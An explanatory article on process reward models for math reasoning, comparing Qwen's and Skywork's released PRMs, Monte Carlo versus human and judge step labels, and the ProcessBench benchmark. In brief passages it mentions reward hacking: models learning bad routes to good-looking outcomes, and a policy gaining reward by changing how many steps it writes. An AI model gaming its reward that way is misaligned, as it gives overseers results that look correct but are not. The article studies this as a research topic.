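# Process Reward Models from Qwen and Skywork, and What They Showed About Step-Level Labels

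## Process reward models and three ways to label a step

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Its main use so far has been in mathematics, where a large language model writes out its working step by step before it states an answer, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, in practice mostly for its final answer. Developers usually build both by retraining an existing language model on labelled solutions. The labels are the hard part, because a program can check a final answer against an answer key, but there is no key for the steps before it.

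Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, released two open PRMs in November 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team released its own in January 2025. The Qwen paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), argued that the usual automatic way of labelling steps produces worse PRMs than having a person or another model label them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

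Researchers wanted step scores, first of all, to find errors. Language models often reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. Annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set from the Qwen team, found a faulty step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions they checked on grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Step scores can also guide a search, because a program can score a half-finished solution and abandon it early if the score is low. In training, they give more detailed feedback than a single score at the end of a long solution, which doesn't show which step earned it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem credit assignment. It also argues that rewarding the reasoning itself is safer, because it leaves a model less room to learn bad ways of reaching a good-looking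 outcome.

### What a step score predicts

Take a class of 40 pupils. Thirty per cent cycle to school, a quarter of the others walk, and the rest take the bus. How many take the bus? The answer is 21. Suppose that the policy model, as the field calls the language model that writes the solutions, produces this:

1. Thirty per cent of 40 is 12, so 12 pupils cycle.
2. A quarter of 40 is 10, so 10 pupils walk.
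3. Together, 12 + 10 = 22 pupils cycle or walk.
4. That leaves 40 − 22 = 18 pupils on the bus.

The mistake is in step 2, which takes a quarter of the whole class instead of a quarter of the 28 pupils who do not cycle.

A number beside step 2 could mean one of two things. The first is whether the reasoning so far is correct, in which case step 2 and every later step are labeled "wrong". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this precise by labeling prefixes, where a prefix is the problem together with all steps up to the current one. If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

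The number could instead express how likely the solution is to end at 21 if some model continues from here. A model that predicts this is a value model. Its score can rise again, since a continuation may correct the slip. The score also depends on which model continues, so the same flawed line has a higher value when a stronger model takes over. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction and reserve the name PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct. Usage is not settled, though. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as this probability of eventual success, and Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, warn in a footnote that some papers use "PRM" for models that behave like value functions.

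ORMs are more like value models than their name suggests. They go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. Their preferred version predicted the mark after every token (a word or piece of a word), and they described it as a value function. Halfway through a solution, an ORM of this kind already estimates whether the final answer will be correct.

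### Labels from people

The most direct way to label a step is to ask someone who can check it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators had a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. When the resulting PRM helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem, the chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time, barely better than the 14.8% for an ORM. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained models' scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels they had trained on. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset. On problems this easy, correct reasoning and a correct answer usually occur together.

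Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with far more labels and harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The team gave them the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid tying them to one method. The team also deliberately selected mostly wrong solutions. It kept retraining its PRM as labeling went on and sent annotators the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highest, since each was sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

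The final PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, clearly beating an ORM. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% against the ORM's 63.8%. The two models had trained on different solutions, so the gaps can't be credited to step labels alone. A smaller experiment used the large PRM in place of human annotators and varied only the kind of supervision, and training on step labels again gave better results.

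In most of PRM800K, labelling stops at the first negative step. One reason is that the steps after a mistake can be hard to judge. In the bus problem, the arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but the step adds a number that should not be there. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls the correctness of such steps ill-defined. Lightman and colleagues also wanted to limit the annotators' work, and finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong. Zhang and colleagues likewise deleted every step after the first one labelled "wrong" from their training data, to avoid confusing the model. Uesato and colleagues had kept the later steps and labelled them all incorrect, which is consistent as long as the label refers to the whole prefix.

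### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels of this quality cost a great deal, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed a way to do without them. They redefined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can measure. Cut the solution off after step *t*. Give the problem and the steps so far to a completion model, a language model that continues the partial solution to the end, and sample *k* continuations. Then count how many arrive at the known answer. In the notation of Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, lightly simplified, the estimate for step *t* is

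$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(r_i, a)$$

where *J* is 1 if continuation *r* ends in the known answer *a*, and 0 if it does not. This is a Monte Carlo label, after the general name for estimation by random sampling. The fraction itself is the soft label. The hard label turns it into a verdict, and the usual rule is lenient: a step is right if even one continuation succeeds, and wrong only if all of them fail.

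Suppose a completion model produces eight continuations from each step of the bus solution, and 6, 2, 1 and 0 of them reach 21.

| Step | Continuations that reach 21 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pupils cycle | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | right | right |
| 2. 10 pupils walk | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | right | wrong |
| 3. 22 cycle or walk | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | right | dropped |
| 4. 18 take the bus | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong | dropped |

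The hard labels place the error at step 4, although a person places it at step 2. The two continuations that succeeded after step 2 did so by correcting that step, for instance by rereading the problem and recomputing the number of walkers. A PRM trained on the hard labels is therefore trained to treat the actual mistake as a correct step.

If each continuation from step 2 has a one-in-four chance of recovering, there is about a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) that at least one of eight will recover and the hard label will miss the error. With 16 continuations the chance is 99%, so more sampling makes this mistake more likely. The rule fails in the opposite direction on difficult problems. If the completion model succeeds only one time in twenty from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail about 66% of the time, and the rule will label the step as wrong. Ding and colleagues call the two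 failures over-estimation and under-estimation.

Soft labels preserve the informative drop from 0.75 to 0.25 at step 2, but they give step 1 only 0.75 even though it is correct, because the completion model sometimes makes errors later. Zhang and colleagues object that such labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish. Eight samples also give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true probability is 0.25.

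Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems in this way, with eight continuations per step. To check the labels, they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter model agreed with the hand marks 86% of the time, and agreement fell with more continuations, as expected from the arithmetic above. The check was narrow because it covered only easy problems and used a completion model ten times larger than the one that labelled the dataset. Soft labels moved closer to the hand marks with more continuations, but PRMs trained on soft labels performed about as well as those trained on hard labels.

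The method became popular because of its result on MATH, where a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels selected better solutions than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because they had about four times as much data, and because the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and so differed from the output of the open models they tested. Since the two training sets differed in the source of the labels, their number and the model that wrote the solutions, the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of label is better.

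### Labels from a judge model

A judge label comes from a language model that checks the reasoning directly. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, a problem and its solution in numbered paragraphs. They prompted it to analyze each paragraph in turn, recalculating where that helped, and to stop at the first error. On the bus problem, a competent judge would flag step 2, as a person would. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o instead rated steps as good, neutral or bad, much like the annotators of PRM800K. Rubrics can also differ in how they treat steps after a mistake. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a later step can count as good if it corrects an earlier one.

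A judge label is meant to show whether a step is correct, while a Monte Carlo label measures a value. Judging also takes fewer generations. The judge reads a solution once, while Monte Carlo labelling at eight continuations per step needs 32 continuations for the bus problem and 80 for a ten-step solution. Monte Carlo labelling also requires a known final answer, which proofs, for example, don't have, while a judge doesn't strictly need one. However, a judge that cannot follow an argument may miss its errors or flag errors that aren't there. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses formal proof checking instead, reports that step labels as late as October 2026 still came mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations.

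### From step scores to a chosen answer

Researchers have mostly compared PRMs using Best-of-N, which samples N solutions to each problem, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and checks its final answer. Suppose the policy model writes eight solutions to the bus problem, of which five end in 18 and three in 21, the correct answer. Majority vote, which needs no reward model, takes the most common answer and gets the problem wrong. Best-of-8 gets it right if one of the three solutions ending in 21 has the top score. Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if at least one of the eight answers is correct, so it is an upper bound for any method of choosing among them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues used as policy model, majority vote averaged 66.2% over seven test sets and pass@8 averaged 74.7%, so even a perfect reward model could improve on majority vote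 by only 8.5 points.

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose with N up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall, as the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A hybrid method weights each solution's vote for its answer by its score. All of these measures check only the final answer, so a solution that makes errors in steps 2 and 3 but reaches 21 by accident counts as a full success.

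Best-of-N compares solutions by a single score, so an aggregation rule must combine the PRM's step scores into one. The common rules take the product, minimum or average of the step scores, or use the last one. The table applies these rules to the solution above and to a correct one. The scores in the first two rows are probabilities of eventual success, as a model trained on soft Monte Carlo labels would ideally produce. Those in the other two rows are probabilities that the step is correct. All the numbers are invented.

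| Solution and type of score | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 18, chance of success | 0.75, 0.25, 0.125, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Ends in 21, chance of success | 0.75, 0.875, 1, 1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Ends in 18, step correct | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Ends in 21, step correct | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

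With correctness scores, the product and the minimum clearly reflect the bad step, but the last value barely does. Steps 3 and 4 contain no new mistake, and a model whose training data stopped at the first error has seen no examples of such steps. When the scores are chances of success, the last value is the natural choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that each of these estimates already takes the rest of the solution into account, so they depend on one another and multiplying them makes no sense. In the table, the product gives a faultless solution only 0.66 because the completion model sometimes failed from the early steps.

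Practice has roughly followed this logic. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which did slightly better than the minimum (78.2% against 77.6%), though they noted that it is biased against long solutions, since ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60. Wang and colleagues took the minimum despite using Monte Carlo labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) then found that the last step's score worked poorly for models trained on PRM800K labels and much better for models trained on Math-Shepherd's. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), whose PRM was trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, also got its best results from the last step's score, and acknowledged that this amounts to using the PRM like an ORM. The PRM still beat an actual ORM, so the step labels may have helped mainly by shaping what the model learned in training, and less by checking steps when choosing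 a solution.

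## What Skywork and Qwen released and disclosed

Skywork and Qwen released their PRMs about two months apart, and anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for both. Skywork made its PRMs by retraining Qwen's mathematics models, and both teams' 7B (seven-billion-parameter) PRMs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The main difference is that Qwen published a paper on how it made its step labels and what went wrong along the way. Skywork published test results and code for running its models, but did not say where its labels came from.

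### Skywork-o1-Open-PRM

Kunlun announced the Skywork o1 series in late November 2024, according to TMTPOST's *Kunlun Tech Launches Skywork o1, a Sophisticated AI Model* (2024). It was one of several Chinese responses to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, introduced that September. The series' open models are an 8B chat model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and two PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that score both mathematics and code. A launch report by the Chinese outlet Machine Heart, reposted by 扬帆出海, described the PRMs as the first open ones adapted to code. Skywork's earlier open reward models had scored only whole answers.

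Skywork's model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights, includes sample code that splits a solution into steps at every line break, which makes the steps very short. In the first sample solution, to a grade-school problem about selling duck eggs, six of the 21 lines contain only a bracket that opens or closes a formula. Qwen splits at blank lines, and the duck-egg solution has none, so Qwen's rule would treat it as a single step.

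Skywork ranks solutions by their average step score. Because the steps are so short, a solution has many of them, and one low score barely changes the average. If one line scores 0.10 and the other twenty score 0.95, the average is still 0.91.

Skywork sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem from three policy models and used each reward model to select one. It compared its PRMs with Qwen's 72B ORM and with open PRMs from the OpenR and RLHFlow projects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven test sets.

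| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork-o1-Open-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no sampling | 56.5 | 36.9 | 58.9 |
| Majority vote over 64 | 60.2 | 45.1 | 62.9 |
| OpenR PRM, 7B | 57.6 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8B | 58.8 | 38.0 | 60.1 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 60.7 | 48.2 | 63.9 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 61.6 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 63.4 | 56.5 | 68.6 |

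Skywork's PRMs, even the 1.5B one, were the only ones to beat majority vote with all three policy models. However, Skywork also applied its averaging rule to the rival PRMs, and another rule might suit them better.

On the model card for its chat model, Skywork claimed that its 7B PRM matches or beats Qwen's 72B ORM on most benchmarks. Its tables support this for one of three policy models. When the answers come from Skywork's chat model, which Skywork had trained with the help of its PRM, the PRM matches or beats the ORM on four of the seven test sets. It does so on three sets with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on none with Llama.

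With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ORM leads only because of the two Chinese-language test sets. On the five English sets, the Skywork PRM averages 60.0 and the ORM 59.6. With Llama, the ORM is well ahead on the English sets too, 57.0 to 52.6. Small differences in these averages mean little because AIME-24 has only 30 problems and AMC-23 only 40, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

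The evidence on code is weaker. Skywork gave no results for rival reward models, saying that nobody had trained them on code. It compared the answer its 7B PRM chose from 64 only with a single answer generated without sampling. Across three policy models and five sets of programming problems, the PRM's choice was better in 11 of 15 comparisons, worse in three and equal in one. The gains were largest on LiveCodeBench, at 5.3 to 7.2 points, but the chat model's score on HumanEval+ fell from 78.7 to 74.4. Without a random pick or another selection method as a baseline, it is unclear how much the step scores contributed to the gains. Skywork's to-do list for the PRMs includes reducing "performance conflicts across different reasoning tasks", which suggests that training one model on several kinds of task hurt its performance on some of them.

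All of these evaluations check only final answers or whether a program passes its tests, not whether a low step score falls on a faulty step. Skywork put step-level evaluation on the same to-do list.

### What Skywork has said about its labels

Skywork does not explain on any of its model cards how it labelled steps for its PRMs. It comes closest on the chat model's card, where it writes that the PRM "effectively captures the influence of intermediate reasoning steps on final outcomes". This would fit a model trained on Monte Carlo labels, which measure that influence, but it could also describe a PRM trained on human or judge labels. According to Machine Heart's launch report, a detailed technical report was due soon, but on the PRM cards Skywork still asks users to cite the model page itself.

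One of two Skywork papers on related models, *Q\** (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), presented a search method that Kunlun later built into the o1 series. The method uses a model that estimates how promising each next step is. To label steps for that model, the team sampled continuations and kept the best one, so a step could earn full marks if even one continuation reached the right answer. This is close to the lenient hard label of *Math-Shepherd*. For its tests on GSM8K, the team also used a separate PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. It left that PRM out of its MATH tests because PRM800K includes problems from the MATH test set. Skywork therefore had experience with both kinds of label five months before it released its own PRMs, so we can't tell from the paper which kind it used for them.

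A month after the release, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the second paper, *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They trained a model to score partial solutions by sampling 16 continuations from every line and using the fraction that succeeded as the target. *Math-Shepherd* had called a model trained in nearly the same way a PRM, but they called theirs a value function for two reasons. The model learns to approximate the completion model's chance of success, and using such scores directly as rewards can lead a policy model to collect more reward just by changing the number of steps it writes.

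Seven of the eight authors also appear in Skywork's citation for the o1 series, but the paper does not say whether they trained the released PRMs in the same way. If they did, their own argument would make those PRMs value models. The models do differ in some respects. Liu and colleagues trained one scoring model for mathematics and another for code, the second from Qwen's coding model, whereas each released PRM handles both subjects and starts from a mathematics model. Skywork has not disclosed the source of the released PRMs' labels, so a good or bad result for one of these PRMs is evidence about that model but not about a labelling method.

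### How Qwen made its PRMs

Qwen's models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, cover only mathematics. Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and used 7B and 72B models from two generations of Qwen's mathematics series to generate six to eight solutions to each, or three to four million in total. They split each solution into steps at blank lines and sampled eight continuations from every step with a Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model of the corresponding size. They then applied the lenient hard-label rule and dropped every step after the first one labelled wrong.

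Labelling at this scale takes a lot of computation. If the average solution had ten steps, three million solutions would require up to 240 million continuations.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then checked every solution as the judge. Zhang and colleagues, who print the prompt in full, told the model to find the first error, explain its nature and cause, and suggest a correction. They then applied what they call consensus filtering, keeping a solution for training only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was or that there was none.

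The bus problem from the previous section shows what the filter keeps and drops. The only detail that matters here is where each method puts the first error.

| Solution | First error by continuations | First error by judge | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in step 2, and two of eight continuations recover from it | step 4 | step 2 | no |
| Error in step 2, and all eight continuations fail | step 2 | step 2 | yes, without steps 3 and 4 |
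| No error, and some continuations succeed from every step | none | none | yes |
| No error, but the problem is so hard that all eight continuations from step 1 fail | step 1 | none | no |

The filter removes both typical failures of Monte Carlo labels, as long as the judge is right. It discards disputed solutions instead of correcting them, which changes the mix of errors in the training data. When a continuation recovers from a mistake, the Monte Carlo labels and a competent judge will disagree, and the filter discards the solution. Most of the remaining mistakes are therefore ones from which none of the eight continuations recovered, and the PRM is trained on few mistakes that a good solver would notice and repair.

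Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. If a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, its continuations will usually reach the right answer too, so Monte Carlo estimation will label every step correct. If the judge also misses the flaw, the solution enters the training set with every step labeled correct.

In a trial with 860,000 solutions, the filter kept about 40%. In a larger trial, it kept 1.5 million of 3 million. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many solutions they used to train the released models.

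Training then turned a model that writes solutions into one that scores them. A language model ends in a layer that predicts the next token. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two linear layers that output a score, and read that score at the last token of each step. If *p* is the predicted probability that a step is right, and *y* is 1 for a step labelled right and 0 for a step labelled wrong, the standard cross-entropy loss for that step is

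$$\ell = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. For a step labelled right, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The loss has no way of telling whether a label is correct. A wrong label penalizes the model for being right, and this is why the team put so much of its effort into filtering.

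### Qwen's headline results

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on Best-of-8 and *ProcessBench*. For Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics test sets, and the reward model picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. In *ProcessBench*, a model must find the first faulty step of a solution or recognize that there is none. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that does badly on either kind gets a low score.

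| Method | Best-of-8, average | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | – |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.2 | 36.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The Qwen models score far higher than Skywork's on *ProcessBench*. Since both 7B PRMs began as the same model, the 31-point gap between them must come from what the teams did afterwards, such as their choice of solutions, labels, step length or subjects. Skywork has disclosed too little to tell which of these mattered. The 7B Qwen model also did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had checked its training data, which scored 61.2 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to find the errors itself. The filter may have removed many of the judge's mistakes, but the PRM also started from a model specialized in mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model prompted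 in the same way, beat both PRMs with 87.9.

The Qwen models are weaker on harder problems. The 7B model's F1 falls from 82.4 on GSM8K to 66.3 on Omni-MATH, where it locates the first error in 55.2% of the faulty solutions. The 72B model's F1 falls from 87.3 to 71.1.

The gains in Best-of-8 are much smaller. A perfect selector would add 8.5 points to majority vote, while the 7B PRM added 1.4 and the 72B PRM added 3.1. Qwen's older 72B ORM scored 68.9, so at that size the work on step labels added only 0.4 points in choosing answers. With 64 candidates, on a partly different group of six test sets, the ORM scored 60.5 and the 72B PRM scored 59.2. The 7B PRM scored 56.1, about the same as majority vote at 56.3.

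Skywork's 7B PRM beat majority vote in Skywork's tests and lost to it in Qwen's. These results are compatible because the two teams used different policy models, numbers of candidates, test sets and aggregation rules. Each team scored other projects' PRMs mainly by the rule it had chosen for its own. The Qwen team scored the Skywork models by the product of the step scores, and in an appendix also by the minimum and the last step, but not by the average that Skywork recommends. Of these three rules, the last step gave the 7B model its highest result, 65.6, which is still below majority vote.

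### What outsiders can reproduce

| | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5B and 7B | 7B and 72B |
| Source of step labels | not disclosed | Monte Carlo labels confirmed by a judge |
| Number of training solutions | not disclosed | not given for the final models |
| Training data and code | not released with the models | not released with the paper |
| Prompt for the judge | none published | printed in full |
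| Licence | Skywork Community License | not stated in the paper |

Anyone can run either family of models and check the published scores. Skywork's public scoring code and worked examples make this easy. Its licence allows commercial use under certain conditions, and the company asks users not to deploy the models in internet services without a security review.

An outsider couldn't retrain the Skywork PRMs, because the central ingredient is unknown. Liu and colleagues gave more detail even about the unreleased scoring models in their own paper, including the problems, the number of continuations, the learning rate and the batch size.

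An outsider could build something similar to Qwen's PRMs. The paper names the models that wrote, continued and judged the solutions, and gives the labelling rule, the filter and the type of loss. It doesn't identify the 500,000 problems or give the learning rate or length of training. If a rebuilt model scored lower than Qwen's, a difference in any of these undisclosed details could be the reason, so the score alone would not show that the method had failed.

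Qwen also released a third, less prominent model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which others can reproduce much more closely. It starts from the same 7B model but trains only on OpenAI's public human labels, and Qwen offers it "solely for reproduction purposes". Qwen counted positive and neutral labels as right and negative ones as wrong, and removed every training problem that also appears in the MATH test set. The model scored 56.5 on *ProcessBench*, 17 points below Qwen's main 7B model and 14 above Skywork's.

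## ProcessBench: human experts mark the first error

To test whether a PRM's low scores fall on faulty steps, researchers need solutions in which a person has already marked the faults. Researchers had few such solutions before December 2024. PRM800K had only 90 suitable complete solutions, because the solutions in its later test data stop at the first error. MathCheck-GSM had 516, but its errors were synthetic. *ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions, and language models made all the errors in them without being told to.

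A checker must identify the first faulty step, or output −1 if there is none. The checker can be a PRM or a critic model, which is a general language model prompted to look for the error.

### Building the test set

The Qwen team took ProcessBench's problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which contain olympiad-level problems. Eight Qwen models and four Llama models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. The team left the four weakest models out of the two olympiad-level sets.

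Some of these models put a blank line after almost every sentence, and others run several deductions together in one paragraph. The team therefore removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines between logical steps. The model altered the text itself in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

Half of the solutions in each set have a correct final answer. The team also selected solutions from a range of models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest would dominate.

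The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial, but they still found many olympiad-level problems hard. Although they only had to find errors, not solve the problems, they hesitated whenever they were unsure how a correct solution would go. The Qwen team then gave them reference solutions to make the labelling faster and more reliable, and told them to still check every step of the model's solution. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, the team accepted the risk that this would tie annotators to one method.

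Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, until three people had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation. It also discarded the under 1% of cases in which the final answer contradicted the answer key but the annotators found no error.

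### One solution, and why only the first error counts

One problem in the set asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved it in five steps, shortened here and counted from 0 as in the dataset:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
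- Step 3: Cosine is even, which means that cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: So *n* = 28.

The human label is 2. The formula in step 2 fails at θ = 0, because cos 0° is 1 and cos 180° is −1. The remark about symmetry just before it is true, which makes the error easy to miss. Symmetry about 180° means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), and that formula would have taken the model from 208° to 152°, the correct answer.

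Step 3 is as hard to judge as the later steps of the bus problem, because it is right that cosine is even, but its −28° comes from the mistake in step 2. The Qwen team avoided disputes over such steps by asking only for the first error.

A stricter rule can also settle the matter. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later test set from Salesforce, counted any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, as in a mathematics competition where only a fully correct proof earns full points. This gave every step a label, but labelling 1,860 steps took over 500 hours of human work. The first-error rule takes less work and leaves less room for disagreement, but it tests a checker only up to the first error in each faulty solution. A checker that finds that error and then misses three others gets full credit.

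### Right answers with wrong steps

All 1,700 solutions with a wrong final answer contain an error, because the team discarded any that didn't. The annotators' more important finding is about the 1,700 solutions with a correct final answer.

| Source of the problems | Solutions | Solutions with an error | Right final answer, but an error in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 207 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
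| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained an error. Monte Carlo labelling and Best-of-N both rely on final answers, so such solutions can distort their results. Zhang and colleagues later used these solutions to test whether PRMs detect the error.

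The increase with difficulty looks solid. It appears for every model that wrote solutions, and the weakest models contributed only to the two easier sets, which should have made the increase smaller. Part of the increase may come from sound solutions becoming rarer on hard problems, rather than from more careless reasoning. Suppose that a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in five problems out of a hundred, whether they are easy or hard. If it solves another 90 soundly, about 5% of its right answers rest on faulty reasoning. If it solves only five others soundly, half of them do.

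The 51.8% rate describes a particular mix of eight Qwen and Llama models from 2024 on one set of problems, not language models in general. A stronger model would solve more of those problems properly, so its rate would probably be lower. The equal split between right and wrong answers doesn't distort these rates, because each covers only solutions with right answers. But the split does determine the overall share of faulty solutions, 65%, so that figure doesn't measure how often these models make errors.

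The discarded solutions add more uncertainty. If 30% of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems were discarded, in line with the average for the whole project, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% (if none of them had an error) to 66% (if all of them did). The upper part of that range is more likely because annotators who agreed that a solution was faulty could still disagree about where the first error was, which made faulty solutions more likely to be discarded than correct ones.

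*ProcessBench* counts missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, along with false calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts. Olympiad problems demand more justification than grade-school ones, so some of the "errors" in olympiad solutions may be gaps in an otherwise correct argument. The team did not ask annotators to record the type of error, so the labels don't show how many are.

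*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern. Human annotators checked solutions with correct answers from Qwen's mathematics models and from Llama models. Faults were more common on harder problems, even though the annotators could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer. In one example, a model assumes three values of an unknown function without giving a reason and still reaches the correct answer.

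The Qwen team found that no model had a notably higher error rate than the others, but Wang, Yang and colleagues found that general-purpose Llama models did much worse than specialized ones on AIME, a hard American school competition. Even a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower error rate than Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, which often skipped steps or made logical errors. Both observations may be correct, because the two studies used different problems and Wang, Yang and colleagues looked at solutions that a reward model had picked from 256 candidates.

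Stronger models produce fewer such solutions, but they still produce some. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions for which all of a weaker model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers relied on faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so these rates are not typical either.

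In a more recent study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions across many subjects. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. They defined errors more narrowly than the Qwen team did, and did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was incomplete.

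### Turning step scores into an F1 score

For each of the four sets, the Qwen team computed an F1 score, defined here as the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The usual F1 score in machine learning combines precision and recall instead. A checker gets a faulty solution right only if it names the exact step where the first error occurs.

Skywork's 7B PRM located the first error in 17.9% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions and passed 31.9% of the correct ones, so its score is

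$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 17.9 \times 31.9}{17.9 + 31.9} = 22.9$$

Skywork's PRM was right about roughly 118 of 661 faulty solutions and 108 of 339 correct ones. A checker that approved every solution would be right 339 times out of 1,000, more often than the PRM, but its F1 score would be 0 because it would never find an error.

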